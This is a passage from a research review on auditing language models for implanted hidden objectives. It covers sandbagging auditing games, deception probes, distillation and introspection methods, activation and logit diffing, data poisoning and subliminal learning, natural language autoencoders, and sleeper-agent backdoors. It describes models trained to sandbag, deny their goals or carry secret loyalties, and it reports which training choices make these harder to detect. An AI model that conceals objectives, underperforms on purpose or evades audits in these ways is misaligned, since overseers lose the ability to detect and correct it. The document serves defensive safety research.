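The auditors were right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. The extreme figures may partly reflect the game's 90% threshold for catching a sandbagger. Their correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, because they gave it a 92% chance of sandbagging on a reasoning test, where it was not sandbagging, and 75% on the hacking exercises.

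By **reading transcripts**, the auditors found nothing suspicious about Cedar but plenty that seemed suspicious about the benign models. Baobab scored 49.9% on a hard science test, and an AI transcript reader took a score so close to 50% as a sign of deliberate underperformance. Yew looked suspicious because it repeated commands that had already failed. It was a copy of the trusted model, padded to look larger, and the auditors expected more from a model of that size.

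Changing the prompt to draw out better performance was no more effective. Oak gained eight points on the hacking exercises, which is why the auditors suspected it of sandbagging there. But some benign models gained as much from other prompts, and Cedar gained less than Yew. Attempts to get the sandbagging models to incriminate themselves also failed.

**Deception probes** were more promising. The auditors trained these simple classifiers on a model's activations to distinguish statements it made while pretending to be honest from those it made while pretending to be dishonest. Cedar scored high across many tests, more consistently than any other model. The auditors did not trust the probes enough to act on this, partly because harmless habits in Baobab and Oak also set them off. Maple's scores looked high as well, but later analysis traced this to the small set of ordinary conversations the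 auditors used as a baseline.

Training on one correct solution was the most effective method. It restored Cedar's full performance and led the auditors to identify Cedar. They ran out of time to try it on the hacking exercises, but later analysis showed that it would have raised Oak's score there by 35 points. Oak's password raises the score by only 13 points, so the size of the gain doesn't reliably show how much a model was holding back. The training also improved benign models, including Baobab, which gained ten points on the science test, so the auditors continued to suspect it.

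A developer could use this training to remove sandbagging without knowing which models do it. However, the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* warns that outside testers do not always have the access needed for training, and that it is hard to supply correct solutions for open-ended tasks. Training may also work less well on a model that sandbags for reasons of its own than on one that responds to a password.

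The auditors had done better in an earlier trial game with simpler models. In 40 person-hours they caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. Between the two games, the builders both hid the sandbagging better and gave benign models strange habits, so comparing the results can't show how much of the added difficulty came from concealment.

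### Questioning a student of the model

One way around a model's denials is to train a second model on its answers and question that one instead. Prasanna and colleagues call this distillation for incrimination. They hoped the second model, the student, would learn the hidden objective more readily than the habit of concealing it.

The researchers trained student models, which began as plain Llama 3.3 70B, on the AuditBench models' everyday answers. Each student learned to match the probabilities that the original model gave to its 20 most likely next words. When the researchers tested the students at several points during training, the confession rate for some behaviors rose and later fell, as though the student first learned the objective and then learned to conceal it.

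They also gave randomly chosen answers to an AI auditor that did not know the objective and had no list of candidate objectives. The results below are for document-trained models with supervised concealment, under the system prompt that forbids denying having a goal.

| Measure | Original models | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that confess | 22% | 65% |
| Auditor at least partly right after 3 answers | 38% | 78% |
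| Auditor at least partly right after 20 answers | 80% | 87% |
| Auditor exactly right after 50 answers | 62% | 49% |

Students quickly reveal the topic of the objective but often not the details. The auditor typically learned from the animal-welfare student's answers that the model advocates for animals, but not that it withholds information from users who might harm them. A sensible audit would therefore use the student to find the topic and then test the original model for the exact behavior.

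The students' figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers measured each student at the point in training when it revealed the objective most often. Finding that point requires knowing the objective. A real auditor would have to examine the student at every stage and decide which answers to believe.

False alarms are a bigger problem. When the researchers trained a student on a model with no implanted objective, the auditor still reported a hidden objective in 82% of draws of 50 answers. Even if the auditor reported one for every student of a model with an implanted objective, a report would raise the probability that a model has one from 20% to only about 23%. The fact that the auditor reports an objective is therefore very little evidence that one was implanted, though the content of the report can be informative.

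The method also depends on how the original model was built and on the choice of student:

- Students of the KTO models confessed in only 7% of answers. The researchers suggest that a model without access to its own objective has little knowledge to pass on.
- Students based on a Llama model with eight billion parameters confessed in 18% of answers, less than the original models.
- Students based on Llama 3.1 70B, which shares its pretraining with the original models, confessed in 63%.

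An auditor would therefore do best to start from an earlier version of the suspect model, which usually only its developer has. If the suspect model is very capable, that earlier version may already be able to hide an objective.

### Training a model to report on itself

Auditors can also train the suspect model to be more forthcoming. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, did this with 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In each one, GPT-4.1 gave a right or wrong answer and then truthfully said whether it was correct. None of the conversations mentioned hidden objectives.

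The researchers then gave the model tasks with a secret second objective, such as booking flights only on one airline despite the cost, and told it to keep the objective confidential. Afterwards they asked whether it had a hidden objective and scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of hidden objectives that the model admits with the share of its admissions that are true, and has a maximum of 1. The trained model scored 0.98 and the untrained one 0. False admissions occurred in at most 1% of cases. By asking further questions, the researchers recovered between 28% and 100% of the objective's details from the trained model across the four tasks, and none from the untrained model.

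These results are much better than anything on AuditBench, but the task was easier. The objective was in the model's instructions, not its weights, so the model only had to report text from its prompt. It also had not been trained to hide the objective.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models with known implanted behaviors, then trained a single LoRA adapter that makes each model describe its own behavior. An auditor adds this adapter to a new suspect model built on the same base model and asks it what is unusual about its behavior.

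With the adapter, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. On the corrected AuditBench models, Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for scaffolded text completion, so the adapter's lead may have been partly due to the older models. The adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

The adapter also worked to some extent on models from other games. The replica of the 2025 auditing-game model admitted 16 of its 52 behaviors with the adapter and two without it. The replica never said that it was trying to please reward models, so an auditor would have had to infer that objective from the admitted behaviors.

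On the two sandbagging models from Taylor and colleagues' game, 33.0% of responses claimed some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% on AuditBench models, which do not sandbag. One such claim therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging. The adapter tends to produce false reports of behaviors like those in its own training data, especially when the auditor applies it to the plain base model.

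The adapter can also memorize the models it learns from. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) reduces this by averaging the weights of pairs of training models, which gives the adapter new models that mix both behaviors. On AuditBench, this raised the share of correct self-descriptions by 4.7 percentage points over the same method without averaging. The gain is modest, but averaging requires no additional model organisms.

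### Grading concealment

AuditBench trains concealment in a separate adapter, so builders could vary its strength more finely than the paper's two kinds of training allow. They could multiply the adapter's update by a factor *c*, from 0 for no concealment to 1 for full concealment. Auditing the model at *c* = 0 would provide the missing baseline.

At each level, builders should measure the confession rate and check that the expression rate has stayed the same. They should also measure how often a tool that turns activations into words names the objective. If the model confesses less often but the tool names the objective as often as before, the model still represents its objective and has become better at hiding it. If both rates fall, the training may have erased some of what the auditor was supposed to find.

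## How the objective was implanted

Training that implants a behavior can also change the model's activations on prompts without the trigger, and the size of this change depends on the training method. An auditing method that examines a model's internals can therefore detect the objective in one model and miss it in another, even if both show the behavior equally often.

### The traces that narrow training leaves

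Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms of one to 32 billion parameters. Builders had fine-tuned each one on a narrow body of text, such as documents with false facts about baking cakes. The researchers ran each organism and its original version on 10,000 random web passages and recorded the middle layer's activations, *h*, over the first five tokens. For each token position *j*, they then averaged the difference over all the passages:

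*d*ⱼ = average of (*h*ⱼ in the organism − *h*ⱼ in the original)

Changes that depend on the passage mostly cancel out, so *d*ⱼ shows what training added regardless of the topic. The researchers interpreted it in three ways:

- The **logit lens** takes the step that normally turns a model's final activations into scores for the next word, and applies it directly to *d*ⱼ.
- **Patchscope** inserts *d*ⱼ into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and records which word comes out.
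- **Steering** adds *d*ⱼ to the activations while the model writes.

When the researchers steered the cake model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began writing a guide to baking cakes. With Patchscope, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were related to the training subject, depending on the kind of organism and the base model.

An agent running on GPT-5 received these results and could send five prompts to both versions of the model. It identified the broad objective for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% for the best chat-only agent, which had 50 prompts. It got most of the details right for 30% of the organisms, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent. The grading behind the 91% was lenient. For many organisms, naming the topic was enough, and AuditBench's judge would probably reject such an answer as too vague.

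Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time. To test this, they took three organisms and replaced the part of each one's activations that lies along *d*ⱼ with the original model's value. All three became worse at predicting the training documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary web text, as overfitting would imply. The third became slightly worse, but replacing unrelated parts of its activations had a similar effect.

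Adding unrelated text to the training data weakened the traces. Mixing 4,000 web passages into 40,000 documents made them much fainter, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5 for its description of the objective. However, the added text also weakened the smallest Llama model's belief in the false facts. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chatbot left few or no traces. The researchers conclude that narrowly trained organisms may be unrealistically easy to audit with internal methods.

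Narrow training doesn't always leave such traces, though. Wang and colleagues trained their medical organisms only to pick an answer option, with contrast examples in the data. On their activation test, a score of 1.0 means that the average difference reveals nothing about the objective. Every organism trained without added chats scored at least 0.989, while cake models trained on documents scored about 0.75 to 0.78.

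### Diluted traces are not always gone

Faint traces in the middle layer may still show up in the model's predictions. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next word. For a word *v* after a text *x*, the difference is

Δ(*v*, *x*) = logit of *v* in the fine-tuned model − logit of *v* in the original

They compute this at 30 positions in each of 1,000 unrelated passages. At each position they list the 100 words whose scores rose most, then count how many lists each word appears in. This method found more relevant words than the activation method at every mixture they tried, up to two parts web text to one part training documents. An agent given these words also described the objective better.

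Kocher and colleagues tried the method on the Llama replica of the 2025 auditing-game model, which had already been through concealment training. The method produced words, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", that related to at least a third of the 52 reward-model errors. Color names also came up in Spanish and multilingual passages, which matches an invented error about Spanish answers that mention a color. An auditor could use these words to choose which topics to investigate, but would still have to work out what the model does with chocolate or colors.

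*Diff Mining* only analyzes existing text. The method in *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) generates text by amplifying the same kind of difference each time the model chooses a word. With one default setting, it recovered exact names and numbers from nearly all the document-trained organisms tested. Both methods need the original model's scores as well as the organism's, but neither needs access to activations or weights.

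### The Model Organism Lottery

The organisms in these experiments differ in both behavior and training. To isolate the effect of training, Szablewski and colleagues trained several models to have the same behavior, using different methods, and matched how often the models showed it.

The researchers implanted each of three quirks (false cake advice, a preference for Italian food and mentions of submarines) using seven methods. In six of them, they fine-tuned finished models on transcripts, on documents or with DPO, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated DPO, is meant to resemble how a quirk might arise during a developer's own training. For this method, they repeated a stage of the original training of OLMo 2, whose training data is public, and put the quirk into fewer than 2.5% of the stage's approximately 378,000 preference pairs.

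Training every combination on both OLMo and Google's Gemma 3 gave 42 models. Another 14 came from repeating the cake training on OLMo with the data in a different order, and five came from repeating the submarine training with newly generated data, for a total of 61.

The researchers audited these models with four internal methods: steering, the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and activation oracles. The Jacobian lens is a version of the logit lens that corrects for the way representations change from layer to layer. The activation oracles described the activations, and another model had to guess the quirk from those descriptions. In the main tests, all four methods compared each organism with the model it came from.

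The table shows the probability the logit lens assigned to words related to the quirk, at the layer where it was highest. All the models are based on OLMo, and the last three rows are the versions without unrelated data.

| Training method | Cake | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| DPO | 0.07% | 0.9% | 20.8% |
| Transcripts | 0.04% | 0.09% | 68.7% |
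| Documents | 2.4% | 0.04% | Excluded |

Many of the smaller values are within the noise, but no implantation method is consistently the easiest or hardest to audit. Of the three methods, documents made the cake quirk most visible, while transcripts did the same for the submarine quirk. The rankings also differed between internal auditing methods, and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, so chance in training is an unlikely explanation for these differences, although the only quirk tested this way was the cake quirk, which was hard to detect in most versions.

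The most consistent result is that integrated DPO gave the lowest or second-lowest score with activation oracles and steering for essentially every quirk on both base models. The apparent exception in the table, 2.4% for Italian food, comes from the middle layer, where the researchers' layer-by-layer analysis found logit lens results for that quirk to be no higher than noise.

The original submarine examples were existing conversations that a model had rewritten to mention submarines. When the researchers used entirely generated examples instead, the quirk was harder to detect, even though the models expressed it about as often.

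### Learning the quirk from another model

Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 student models, each on answers written by a teacher model that already had the quirk. Students of OLMo-based teachers started as clean Gemma models, and vice versa. Most of the teachers came from the 61 models, but a few were only instructed to show the quirk.

Activation oracles led to the right quirk in 16.3% of attempts on students of trained teachers, compared with 41.1% on directly trained models, when the models expressed their quirks at matched rates. The rate was 28.9% for students of transcript-trained teachers, 21.7% for students of document-trained teachers and 5.6% for students of DPO teachers. Students of models trained with ordinary DPO were harder to audit than integrated DPO models (6.0% against 10.8%) and took far fewer resources to make.

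The researchers suggest that data written specially to implant a quirk has an unnatural style, which leaves its own mark on the model. A student model may avoid that mark because it is trained on the quirk only in the teacher's normal style of answering.

In contrast, Prasanna and colleagues' student models confessed more readily than their teachers, but only when student and teacher shared the same pretraining. So distillation may expose an objective when the two models are closely related and hide it otherwise. The comparison is loose, though, because those students learned from word probabilities, which carry more information than the text alone, and because confessions and activation oracles measure different things.

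### Why mixing in data had no consistent effect

Minder and colleagues found that mixing in even a little unrelated data made model organisms harder to audit. The Lottery study used equal amounts of unrelated and quirk data, and the effect on activation oracles was inconsistent. In eight comparisons on OLMo, mixing clearly lowered the detection rate twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times.

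Matching the expression rates may explain part of this. Minder and colleagues kept the number of quirk documents fixed, so the added text could also weaken what the model learned. Szablewski and colleagues instead adjusted the training until the behavior was equally strong. For the cake quirk on OLMo, DPO took 2,688 preference pairs without mixing and 13,504 with it, roughly half of which were about cake. The mixed model therefore saw about two and a half times as many cake examples, which could offset the dilution.

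Matching can't explain everything, because in two of Minder and colleagues' three models the traces faded with much less loss of belief in the false facts. They also tested mixing only on document-trained models, with tens of thousands of documents, whereas the Lottery's document-trained models needed at most 1,440 examples. Mixing may help mainly when a model has seen a lot of text on one subject. Builders who mix in unrelated data should measure whether this makes the objective harder to detect.

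### Documents and transcripts in AuditBench

AuditBench also implants each behavior in two ways, by training on documents or on transcripts, and the detection rate depends heavily on which one is used. Of the four training combinations that Sheshadri and colleagues used, documents with supervised concealment produced the models that were easiest to audit, and transcripts with KTO produced the hardest. The gap between document-trained and transcript-trained models is widest for the best tool, scaffolded text completion. It succeeded in about 85% of runs on document-trained models, and its overall rate implies about 31% on transcript-trained ones.

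Document-trained models sometimes reproduce their training documents. Tan and colleagues (2026), in *your model organisms might be fried*, sampled 18,584 completions from the smaller Qwen versions without telling them that they were the fictional model PRISM-4. The completions mentioned PRISM-4 or its developer 15.2% of the time. The researchers judged 41% of a sample of these mentions to be completely unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behavior as an established fact. By these figures, an auditor who reads 100 completions would expect about three to reveal the behavior when the prompt had nothing to do with it.

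In a comment on the post, a team of independent researchers describes a way to find such passages. They have the suspect model write many completions, then rank them by how much more probable each one is under that model than under a trusted one. On AuditBench, an agent given the top-ranked completions detected the behavior in 73% of runs on average and came close to a perfect score on the document-trained models.

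Comparing weights also works mainly on document-trained models. The 2026 conference paper *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* starts from the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix and splits it with a singular value decomposition:

W_trained − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term changes the layer's output in one direction, *u*, in response to one direction in its input, *v*, and σ gives the size of the effect. The method keeps only the largest term, which isolates the implanted behavior if fine-tuning concentrated it there. On AuditBench, the method did substantially better than earlier methods on document-trained models but stayed near the baseline on transcript-trained ones. A method that amplifies differences in word scores did about as well as the weight method. It can work without the original model by comparing the suspect model with a copy of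 itself that is given a safety prompt.

These results don't show that documents always make an objective easier to find. AuditBench's document-trained models saw far more examples about their behavior than the transcript-trained ones, and Sheshadri and colleagues didn't match the two groups' expression rates. In the Lottery study, which did match them, the logit lens revealed less of the Italian food preference in the document-trained model than in the transcript-trained one.

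### Why a less damaged model can be easier to audit

Wang and colleagues tested 19 of the Lottery organisms with the logit lens and found that the more carefully trained ones were easier to audit. The lens revealed more about an organism's quirk when the organism had kept more general knowledge, as measured by a multiple-choice exam called MMLU (correlation 0.76). The amount it revealed also correlated with chat quality (0.61) and with how natural the model's reasoning looked (0.58).

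With 19 organisms, the 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from roughly 0.47 to 0.90. The organisms share only three quirks, so they may not be independent, which would make the interval wider. The quirk might also explain some of the correlation. On OLMo, ordinary DPO took 368 preference pairs to implant the submarine quirk and 2,688 to implant the cake quirk, so the submarine models may have suffered less damage. The lens also revealed far more about the submarine models than about the cake models.

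A second experiment avoids this problem by comparing two versions of the same organism. Wang and colleagues took 80 models from Pando, a suite in which small models apply a hidden rule to decisions such as whether to buy a car. Pando's builders had used supervised fine-tuning, and Wang and colleagues retrained each rule with DPO. The more a model's knowledge and chat quality improved, the more useful the logit lens tended to become for working out its rule.

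Damage to a model can destroy evidence as well as create it. One of the original Pando models had learned to answer with a single word, so it gave no reason when asked to explain its decision. The logit lens also depends on the model representing its objective in terms that correspond to ordinary words, and a damaged model may do this less clearly while still acting on its rule.

Two of the medical organisms had learned to choose low doses for Asian patients, and both did so on the same question. In both, the Jacobian lens turned up words about the patient's race, which would show an auditor the trigger. It turned up words such as "minimal", which would show the reaction, only in the model that had kept more medical accuracy.

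The gender-bias organisms showed the reverse pattern, so builders can't tell from an organism's quality alone how hard it will be to audit.

### When a benchmark measures its own recipe

A suite built with a single training recipe may mostly measure how well auditing methods work on models trained that way. AuditBench's best tool would seem to find about six in seven objectives if the suite contained only document-trained models, but fewer than one in three if it contained only transcript-trained models.

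The implantation method can also distort comparisons between objectives. If builders implanted broad objectives with documents and narrow ones with transcripts, broad objectives might look easier to find even if breadth had no effect. Using one method throughout avoids this error, but the result may hold only for that method. A better design implants the whole family of objectives again with at least one other method and reports detection rates separately for each. Students of DPO-trained models would be a good choice for the second version, because they take few resources to make and were among the hardest to audit in the Lottery study.

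Nobody knows which training recipe best resembles how a real model might acquire a hidden objective. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks from earlier stages of training to be harder to detect, because later training would blend them into everything else the model learns. But Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *narrow finetuning is different*, point out that a model that really schemes against its developers might represent scheming internally even in unrelated situations. Its activations could then contain the same kind of trace that makes narrowly trained model organisms easy to audit.

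## Traces in the training data

An auditor with the training data can look for the examples that taught the model its objective, without waiting for the objective to appear in the model's behavior. The difficulty depends on what share of the examples teach the objective, how openly each one shows it, and whether the auditor knows what to look for.

An objective that is hard to detect from a model's behavior may still be easy to find in its training data. A trigger that comes up once in a million real conversations has to appear often in the training data for the model to learn it. Complex objectives can also need more examples than simple ones. Lamerton and Roger's secret loyalty, for instance, took far more training examples than their fixed-phrase backdoor, so it left more evidence in the data.

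How openly the training data states an objective determines whether one example is enough to reveal it. In the 2025 auditing game, the invented documents described the reward-model errors outright, so a single search could expose them. If the data had contained only recipes that included chocolate, an auditor would have had to notice the pattern across many of them and then guess the reason for it.

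### Diluting the secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger tested the effect of the share of poisoned examples in the training data. These examples were meant to implant a loyalty in the model. They trained three seven-billion-parameter models on about 48,000 poisoned examples each and varied only the amount of ordinary chat mixed in.

Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 100 random transcripts from each mixture on how concerning each one was as training data, from 1 to 5. Its instructions did not mention loyalty or politics.

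| Poisoned share | Expression rate | Transcripts rated 5 | Of these, from the poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 3 | 1 |

The differences in expression rate are within sampling error, so dilution did not clearly weaken the loyalty. Behavioral audits remained ineffective. Even when the auditor knew the politician's name, the fixed prompts produced only two detections in 450 responses.

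Because the monitor's counts are tiny, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 29% to 96% for 5 out of 7 and 1% to 91% for 1 out of 3. At the two higher shares, a monitor that gave out the same number of top ratings at random would do at least as well in under 0.3% of cases. At the lowest share it would do so in 9% of cases, so that result could be luck. The researchers also counted any top-rated transcript from the poisoned data as a hit, so some hits may not show the loyalty.

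A decline in precision, the share of top-rated transcripts that are poisoned, is expected even if the monitor judges each transcript equally well throughout. Let *π* be the poisoned share, *t* the probability that a poisoned transcript gets the top rating, and *f* the probability that an ordinary one does. Then

precision = *πt* / (*πt* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Each sample contained two ordinary transcripts with the top rating, so *f* is about 2%. The three samples should have contained about 22 poisoned transcripts in total, and nine poisoned transcripts received the top rating, so *t* is roughly 40%. These values give a precision of 74%, 57% and 39% at the three shares, close to the observed 71%, 60% and 33%. At a share of 0.01%, precision would be 0.2%, or one poisoned transcript in every 500 that the monitor flags.

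Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged example is enough to start an investigation. But the ordinary transcripts with top ratings would start one too, and a clean dataset of similar chats would presumably contain just as many of these false alarms.

Builders can measure a monitor like this more precisely without making a new mixture for every share of poisoned transcripts. They could have it rate 1,000 poisoned and 1,000 ordinary transcripts, estimate *t* and *f*, and calculate its precision at any share. They would still need to train a model at that share to confirm that the model learns the objective.

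### How many examples an auditor has to read

As with rare triggers, the chance that a random sample of *n* examples contains at least one carrier of the objective is 1 − (1 − *π*)ⁿ. The last column of the table is for an auditor who recognizes only 40% of the carriers, as the monitor did.

| Share of carriers | Chance that 100 examples include one | Examples for a 95% chance of including one | Examples for a 95% chance of recognizing one |
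|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | Over 99.9% | 23 | 59 |
| 3.125% | 96% | 95 | 239 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 | 748 |
| 0.1% | 10% | about 3,000 | about 7,500 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 | about 75,000 |

In all three diluted mixtures, therefore, a sample of 100 transcripts is likely to include a carrier. The experiment provides little evidence about shares of 0.1% or less, where a sample of that size would usually contain none. At 0.01%, an auditor using the same monitor on 75,000 transcripts would have to find about three true hits among some 1,500 false ones.

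The share of poisoned documents can be far lower than that. Lamerton and Roger cite work by Souly and colleagues in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor during pretraining, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. In a corpus of 100 million documents, 250 is one in 400,000, and a random sample would need about 1.2 million documents to have a 95% chance of including a poisoned one.

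An auditor who knows what to look for can find carriers even when they are a small share of the data. Suppose carriers make up 0.01% of transcripts and all of them name the politician, as do 0.1% of ordinary transcripts. If the auditor searches for the name, about 9% of the results will be carriers. The auditor then needs to read only 32 results for a 95% chance of reading at least one carrier, compared with 30,000 transcripts chosen at random.

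### When no single example gives it away

Some traits pass from one model to another through data that looks harmless. In this process, called subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's writing on an unrelated subject.

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved an animal and had it write multiple paraphrases of 1,000 sentences on other subjects. They discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning or contained words associated with the animal, then trained a copy of the model on 10,000 of the rest. When the animal was the dolphin, the trained copy named it as its favorite 19 percentage points more often than one trained on paraphrases from a model without the instruction. The effect was 11 points for eagles and less than four for each of three other animals.

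Paraphrases of insults to dolphins had almost as large an effect, 18 points. An auditor who read them all would probably expect the student to dislike dolphins.

It is unclear how often this would happen in ordinary training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models on number sequences from a teacher model that favored a particular animal. In one case, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights instead of a LoRA adapter. They could not study OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which Gisler and colleagues used, so their explanation may not cover the paraphrase results. Still, builders who use LoRA to make this type of model organism should check that the trait also appears with full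 fine-tuning.

*From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports that neither frontier models nor human annotators can effectively spot such signals in training data. It proposes using the dataset as a whole to predict a model's behavior before training.

Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, also look at the whole dataset, but use only its text. Their datasets carry a bias toward a subject such as the UK or Catholicism, although a filter has removed every explicit mention of it. They turn each answer *a* into an embedding *φ*(*a*), a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract the embedding of an unbiased model's answer *c* to the same prompt. They then average over the dataset:

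Φ = average of (*φ*(*a*) − *φ*(*c*))

Finally, they list the 20 terms in a large vocabulary whose embeddings are closest to Φ. When they had a clean copy of the model that wrote the data, the list included a term related to the true bias for 97% of datasets, and one related to any given wrong bias 7% of the time. When they had to compare against other models, the figures were 57% and 11%. The terms often reveal only a general category, such as religion for the Catholicism datasets, and don't show whether the data favors or opposes the subject.

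Every example in these datasets came from a biased model. If only a share *π* had come from one, the average shift would be *π* times as large. Random variation in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so an auditor would need 1/*π*² times as many examples to see the shift equally clearly. At *π* = 1%, that is 10,000 times as many. More examples would not average out differences in style between the model that wrote the data and the one used for comparison.

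### How much data access adds

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) compared auditors with and without access to the training data. The auditing agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, had to tell eight harmful fine-tuned models from five benign ones. The harmful models had learned to comply with dangerous requests, often only under a particular condition, and their training data passed standard content filters. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10.

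The table shows the detection rate at the score threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate. The last column shows the probability that a randomly chosen audit of a harmful model scores higher than a randomly chosen audit of a benign model, where 0.5 is chance.

| What the agent can do | Detection rate | Probability of ranking correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Question the models | 1.4% | 0.563 |
| View training examples | 23.1% | 0.849 |
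| Both | 20.3% | 0.788 |
| Both, and read a summary of the whole dataset | 43.7% | 0.833 |
| Use all tools | 56.2% | 0.811 |

The detection rates at a 1% false positive rate are fragile, because 1% of 100 benign audits is a single false alarm. Removing the ability to run Python code from the full set of tools cut the detection rate from 56.2% to 4.2%, but at a 5% false positive rate it made almost no difference (60.1% against 59.5%). By the measure in the last column, which doesn't depend on a threshold, only one set of tools beat the training data alone, and only slightly. That set, which scored 0.865, let the agent view examples, question the models and run a standard set of harmful requests adapted to the attack it suspected. Questioning the models without the data was barely better than guessing.

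The training data helped partly because the agent could use it to decide what to ask the model. In some audits, the agent found a trigger in the training examples and then tried it on the model, which removes most of the difficulty that a rare trigger adds.

One dataset contained only 1% harmful examples. The agent could view one example per step, and its audits lasted around 20 steps, so even if it had spent every step reading data, it would have had only an 18% chance of seeing a harmful one. The agent caught the model trained on this dataset once it could get a summary from other models that had read all the data in pieces. It did worst on a model trained on number sequences from a misaligned teacher. When it did flag that model, it often did so because the wording of the prompts made it suspect a different kind of attack.

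### Auditing without the data

Outside auditors often have no access to a model's training data, and even a developer may find no trace of an implanted objective in it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that examines the model's internals and can sometimes reveal the objective in either case.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The verbalizer, *V*, turns an activation *h* into a short text, and the reconstructor, *R*, tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Training makes the average of

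‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²

as small as possible, so the text has to contain information about the activation. Both models start as copies of the model under study. Before the main training, they practice on summaries in which Claude guesses what a model would be thinking about as it reads a passage.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested the method on the model from the 2025 auditing game. They trained the autoencoder on general text that excluded the invented documents. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model and won if it established that the model knew its habits exploited documented reward-model errors. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the verbalizer described the activations as relating to known reward-model biases.

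Without access to the training data, agents with the autoencoder won 12% to 15% of the time. Anthropic puts the rate for agents without the autoencoder at under 3%, even when they had other internal tools.

However, the audited model had been trained on the invented documents, and the autoencoder started as a copy of that model. Some of the autoencoder's texts included the name of the fictional study that the documents describe. The method may therefore do worse on a model that acquired its objective without being trained on a description of it.

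Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, won more often than agents that could search all the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents tend to expect misalignment to come from later training, so those with all the data mostly searched the data from later training. Agents with only the pretraining data often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. The autoencoder helped agents that had all the data, but not those that had only the pretraining data.

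The verbalizer's texts can be wrong even when reconstruction is accurate. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment on a small Qwen model in which the practice summaries contained only implausible statements. The resulting autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighboring words and check them with other methods.

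The training data can provide such a check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the autoencoder's texts suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. These texts led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not.

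## Model size

The models that developers most need to audit are much larger than most model organisms. If size itself changes how hard an objective is to find, detection rates measured on small models will not hold for large ones.

An implanted objective could be harder or easier to detect in a larger model. A larger model picks up finer distinctions from its training data, so it might learn a narrower trigger, and it might also deny its objective more convincingly. But it may represent the objective in a form that methods that examine the model's internals can detect more easily, and it may describe its own behavior more accurately.

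The auditor's ability is a separate factor from the size of the audited model, but the two often change together. For example, both increase when a developer uses its newest model to audit the next, larger one. A steady detection rate could then mean that size makes no difference, or that larger models are harder to audit and auditors have improved just enough to compensate.

### The sleeper agents result

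Anthropic's 2024 experiments on "sleeper agents", models that behave helpfully until a trigger phrase appears, gave an early reason to worry about model size. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post about an attempt to replicate the work, reports that safety training in the original experiments did not remove the backdoors, and that the backdoors were more resistant to removal in larger models.

Later experiments on Llama models gave less consistent results. Training on answers written in pirate language stopped the backdoor behavior in all three 70-billion-parameter models, but in only one of the two 8-billion-parameter models. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the small model that kept the behavior had received less backdoor training than the larger ones, and the choice of optimizer also affected the results. Even where the pirate training worked, the backdoor behavior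 returned once the researchers trained the model to talk normally again.

Resistance to removal is also different from resistance to detection. A backdoor that survives safety training may still be easy to find.

### One objective at three sizes

Lamerton and Roger trained their secretly loyal model at three sizes of Qwen 2.5, using the same data. The table shows detections by the five techniques with fixed prompts.

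| | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression rate | 70.0% | 69.5% | 70.0% |
| Behaves normally when the extreme views are absent | 98.0% | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Behaves normally when the politician is a different one | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Detections when the auditor doesn't know the politician (levels 1 to 3) | 0 of 450 | 0 of 450 | 0 of 450 |
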